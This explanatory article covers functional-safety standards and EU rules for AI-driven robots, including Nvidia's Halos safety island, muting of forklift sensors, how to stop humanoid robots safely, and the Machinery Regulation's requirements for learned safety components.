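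The event listing claims that the Supervisor supports compliance with ISO 13849 and ISO 10218, which is a weaker claim than saying it is certified to them. In the Machine Minds podcast episode *Scaling Robots Beyond the Safety Cage with Andrew Singletary and Amir Sharif*, the company's leaders discuss a gap between academic definitions of safety and industry's expectations, which include safety functions that keep working when a sensor breaks.

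### What a safety rating measures

The field of functional safety deals with broken sensors and similar faults. IEC 61508 is its general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of a machine's controls. Both start from a safety function, such as "stop the arm when someone opens the gate", and limit how often it may fail.

For random hardware faults, engineers can calculate a rate. In the simplest case, with one channel and no backup, it is

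$$\lambda_{\text{undetected}} = \lambda_{\text{dangerous}}\,(1 - DC)$$

where $\lambda_{\text{dangerous}}$ is the rate of faults that would disable the safety function, and $DC$ is the share of them that the machine's self-tests catch in time to stop it. If a controller has one such fault per million hours and its self-tests catch 90%, one goes undetected every 10 million hours. A second channel reduces the rate further, until faults that disable both channels dominate.

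Software bugs don't occur at random in this way, so the standards control them mainly by requiring written specifications, reviews and tests during development. These requirements get stricter as the potential harm increases.

ISO 13849 sorts safety functions into performance levels from a to e. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours. Robot makers often combine it with Category 3, a design in which a single fault can't disable the safety function, as Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains.

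The SR-1, a system that lets industrial robots work without a fence, has both ratings. According to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*, its rate is $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one per 5.8 million hours. A "dangerous failure" here means that the safety function stops working, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A thousand of these systems running continuously would have about three such failures every two years. The rate excludes cases where the function works as designed but the design is wrong.

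The kitchen arm's filter could run on hardware with the same rating and still let the gripper hit a glass that the camera software has misplaced. The barrier theorem has the opposite gap, because it covers the choice of action but assumes that the computer carries out the calculation. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence for several separate claims:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What can still cause harm |
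|---|---|---|
| The safety function runs despite faults | Failure-rate calculations and a controlled development process | The function enforces the wrong limit |
| Its corrections keep the machine inside the safe set | A barrier proof | The filter has the wrong position for an object |
| The sensors detect what they need to | Detection tests | A person or object unlike those in the tests |
| Staying inside the safe set prevents injury | A risk assessment and injury data | A hazard that nobody considered |

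When a certificate covers a whole robot, it is easy to confuse reliable safety functions with harmless contact. The Mantis MR-1, an arm sold for use without fences, can move at up to 10 metres per second with a 5 kg load. Rocking Robots reports that the Finnish certifier SGS Fimko assessed it under ISO 13849-1 and ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots. At top speed the load alone carries 250 joules, over 900 times the 0.265 joules that Römer and colleagues' braking filter allowed for contact with a free hand. The ISO 13849 result means that the parts that slow and stop the arm are reliable, not that a blow at full speed would be harmless.

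Certifiers do assess some behaviour. IEC 61496, for example, covers devices that detect people, and Motion and Mechatronics reports an assessment of the ADAR One sensor under that standard and the two functional-safety standards. Such assessments suit a sensor with a narrow job because engineers can specify what it must detect and at what distance. It is much harder to specify every situation in which a robot should recognise that a pan is hot.

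Google DeepMind distinguishes its learned safeguards from safety-rated ones. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational layers around Gemini Robotics, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The Gemini Robotics models can detect a person entering their work area and are designed to stop, but the company says this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also makes users responsible for operating the robots safely.

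That is a fair description of a learned check. But the cheese comparison works only if the layers fail in different situations, and a model that both judges danger and detects people may fail at both in the same unfamiliar scene. A factory that uses the model near workers would still need a safety-rated stopping function that doesn't depend on it.

### Nvidia's Halos for Robotics

Nvidia sells much of what a manufacturer needs for the first claim in the table. Halos for Robotics, which it launched on 22 June 2026, combines the IGX Thor computer with safety software and example applications. The main processors run the AI models. A separate "safety island" on the same chip has its own power, clock and connections, so it can still send a stop signal if the main processors crash.

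NVIDIA describes the island as "SIL 3 capable". SIL, or safety integrity level, is the IEC 61508 scale, and SIL 3 allows a function in continuous use at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. The word "capable" matters because the rating of a finished safety function also depends on its sensors, its software and the brakes it activates.

One of the example applications adds cameras around the building to the sensors on the robot. It has four parts:

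1. A neural network detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and turns their movements into events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A monitor looks for conditions in which the network may be unreliable, including blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike its training data.
3. Another program combines events from different cameras, passes on those with high enough confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
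4. A state machine on the safety island uses these events to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its own safety functions.

A state machine is a program with a fixed set of conditions and fixed rules for moving between them, so engineers can check all of its decisions. They can't do the same for the neural network that supplies its inputs.

### Muting a forklift's own sensors

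Nvidia's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's sensors register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. Temporarily turning off the sensors' safety function, which engineers call muting, lets the forklift work at full speed.

The cameras watch the loading area and a virtual line across the trailer's entrance. When the forklift has crossed the line and the cameras detect no workers in the area, the state machine mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. If a worker steps into the area, the state machine switches the onboard system back on. The state machine also responds if the monitor reports a problem, such as steam in front of a camera or a light that has gone out.

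The decision to mute therefore depends on a neural network detecting no one, which happens both when the loading area is empty and when the network misses a worker. The monitor helps when the whole image looks unusual, but it may not react to a worker crouching behind a pallet in a well-lit, otherwise ordinary scene. Even if the loading area is empty, someone may have entered the trailer before the forklift, and the cameras would not show them unless they cover the inside.

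Muting also removes a backup when the forklift moves fastest. If the cameras miss one worker in 10,000 and the forklift's own sensors independently miss one in 1,000, both systems miss the same worker once in 10 million entries. Muting the onboard system raises that rate to one in 10,000. If workers enter ten times a day during muting, the cameras miss one about every 24,000 hours, even with a better safety processor. That is over 400 times as often as SIL 3 would allow a dangerous failure.

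Filtering out low-confidence events is cautious when the event is "the forklift is inside the trailer", but it can suppress a correct warning that a worker has entered. Discarding late events can also suppress such a warning. A safer rule would mute the onboard system only while fresh evidence keeps confirming that the area is clear. Developers can customise these rules, so the protection depends partly on each installation.

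The watched area also has to be large enough for the forklift to stop in time. Suppose the forklift reverses toward the entrance at 2 m/s, the cameras and software take half a second to react, and the loaded forklift brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 3 metres in the 2.5 seconds before it stops. A worker walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 4 metres in that time, so the cameras have to detect the worker at least 7 metres away.

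Muting can be reasonable despite these problems. Light curtains stop a machine when something breaks a beam, and factories already mute them for the few seconds a pallet takes to pass through. Staff may also be tempted to disable a forklift's sensors altogether if it stops constantly. But a factory using the trailer system needs a measured miss rate for its own loading area, including for workers in unusual positions. Nvidia calls the example a safety concept that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected, which provides less assurance than a certificate for a working installation.

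### How standards treat AI components

To apply IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, engineers must be able to specify what a safety function should do and trace each requirement to a part of the design. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "detect a crouching worker" to particular parameters in a neural network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses this problem by classifying AI systems according to their role and how well existing methods can assure their safety.

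The roles matter most for safety wrappers. In simplified form, with examples added, they are:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety function | A network that detects people and triggers a stop |
| B | A tool for developing a safety function | A model that writes test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A VLA model whose mistakes make the wrapper intervene more often |
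| D | Outside the safety function and isolated well enough not to affect it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that fill the gaps. Nobody has yet identified a satisfactory set of methods for Class III. A VLA model probably belongs in Class III today, while a network with a narrow task, such as detecting people from a fixed camera, is more likely to qualify for Class II.

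This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep the VLA model outside the safety function. A model behind a conventional wrapper is at level C, so the assessor can concentrate on the wrapper. A filter like KNOWS, which uses the VLA model's attention to decide which object to stop protecting, would move part of that model to level A. The same applies to a language model that writes the limits for a barrier filter. TR 5469 also describes designs in which a simpler component keeps an AI system within limits or switches to a backup, as the older Simplex architecture does.

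TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance, not requirements that a product could pass or fail. The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply requirements. Nvidia leads the group writing it and also sells a platform that manufacturers will use to meet it. Companies with relevant expertise often help write standards, but Nvidia's two roles are a good reason for independent assessors to examine the evidence closely.

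At level A, an assessor can ask for representative test data, a measured miss rate and a monitor for unfamiliar images. As with conformal prediction, that evidence holds only if the test scenes resemble the factory, and requirements won't remove this basic difficulty.

### When stopping is dangerous

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that works in factories and warehouses. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) names Agility as the first company to use Halos and lists Amazon and Toyota's Canadian factories among Agility's customers. Agility is building the Halos computer and software into its own system for detecting people. Nvidia's accredited inspection laboratory will examine how well the parts fit together, and an outside certifier will then assess the complete system.

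After detecting a person, a robot has to respond safely. Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a Category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and a Category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. (These stop categories are unrelated to the Category 3 design in ISO 13849.) Cutting the power works for most robot arms because their brakes then hold the joints in place, but a humanoid without power falls over.

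The fall can be worse than the original danger. If a humanoid weighs 65 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases up to

$$mgh = 65 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 570 \text{ joules}$$

Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem either. In a simple model of balance, a robot with rigid joints tips further at a rate that depends on how far it has already tipped:

$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

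Here $x$ is the horizontal distance from the edge of the robot's foot to its centre of mass. If the centre of mass starts 1 cm past the edge, it is about 14 cm past after one second.

A walking robot usually has to take another step to stop. In the same model, it must place its foot $v\sqrt{h/g}$ ahead of its centre of mass, at what roboticists call the capture point. That distance is 15 cm at 0.5 m/s and 45 cm at 1.5 m/s. The safest way to stop may therefore be to step toward the person the robot has just detected.

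ISO 25785-1, a standard still in development, proposes separate safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". This category covers legged robots and self-balancing wheeled ones, since both fall when they lose power. Nvidia is contributing to the standard.

To be useful, the standard will have to allow a stop that keeps the balancing system running, but balancing then becomes part of the safety function. The motors, tilt sensors and control software need to be reliable enough to keep the robot upright after a fault, whereas a fault in an ordinary arm can trigger the brakes. If the robot learned to balance by reinforcement learning, the assessor also has to assess a level A neural network.

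One way to reduce this burden is to have the robot kneel, or take another stable posture, before its power is cut. This takes time and space. A humanoid 1.75 metres tall can hit someone about that far away if it falls, or farther if its arms are outstretched. If it needs two seconds to kneel and a worker approaches at 1.6 m/s, it has to start kneeling when the worker is about 5 metres away. Reliable long-range detection would let Digit start early enough.

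The right final posture also depends on the task. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that engineers should approve exit states for autonomous robots in advance, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act doesn't create a new problem. A humanoid carrying a heavy box might need to put it down before kneeling.

In September 2025, TÜV Rheinland certified AiMOGA's humanoid robot Mornine under machinery rules that the EU is about to replace, according to a company announcement in RoboticsTomorrow's *World's First* (2025). The certificate covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety.

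### What EU law requires from January 2027

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It allows for robots that can't safely lose power. A normal stop must end with the motors' power off, but a machine may also have an "operational stop" that keeps the power on, as long as it monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop must not create "additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include kneeling. The regulation also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall or overturn, so a humanoid's manufacturer can't treat falling as an acceptable way to stop.

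The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to systems of this kind that a manufacturer builds into a machine. Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as Cristal Standards (2025) also points out. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after the customer starts using them. On a broad reading, it also covers a network whose behaviour came from training, even if the manufacturer has since frozen its parameters. A frozen neural network that detects people would therefore need an outside assessment on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, it would fall under the ordinary rules for person detectors, which let a manufacturer assess its own product if it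 fully follows suitable official standards.

The requirement for an outside assessment depends on whether machine learning performs a safety function. A VLA model behind a conventional wrapper wouldn't trigger it on those grounds, so SiliconANGLE's suggestion that the rule could apply to any machine running on a foundation model is too broad for this requirement. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to keep machine learning out of the safety function. This makes assessment easier, but it could also discourage learned checks for dangers that simpler filters can't recognise, such as water above a laptop.

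Other requirements apply more widely. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must:

- keep the machine within "its defined task and movement space"
- record data about the safety decisions of its software, which the manufacturer must keep for a year
- allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards from changes in behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee when it sells the machine. A machine must not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

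A barrier filter or a simple position limit could keep a robot within its movement space. Keeping it within a defined task is harder when a VLA model accepts any written instruction. "Put things away" could include moving a knife, and neither the model nor a distance filter contains a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden tasks. A manufacturer could enforce a list of permitted tasks by checking the robot's plan, but the robot would lose some of the flexibility that makes these models attractive.

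The regulation doesn't cover ordinary road vehicles, so it won't set rules for how Waymo or Nvidia should check a driving model. It also exempts machines built specifically for temporary research use in laboratories, and some household appliances.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from January 2027.

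EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments under the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, but that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. Until official standards for AI are available under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use suitable standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements. Where no such standard exists, a manufacturer selling a robot with a learned person detector after 20 January will have to persuade an assessor with its own evidence.
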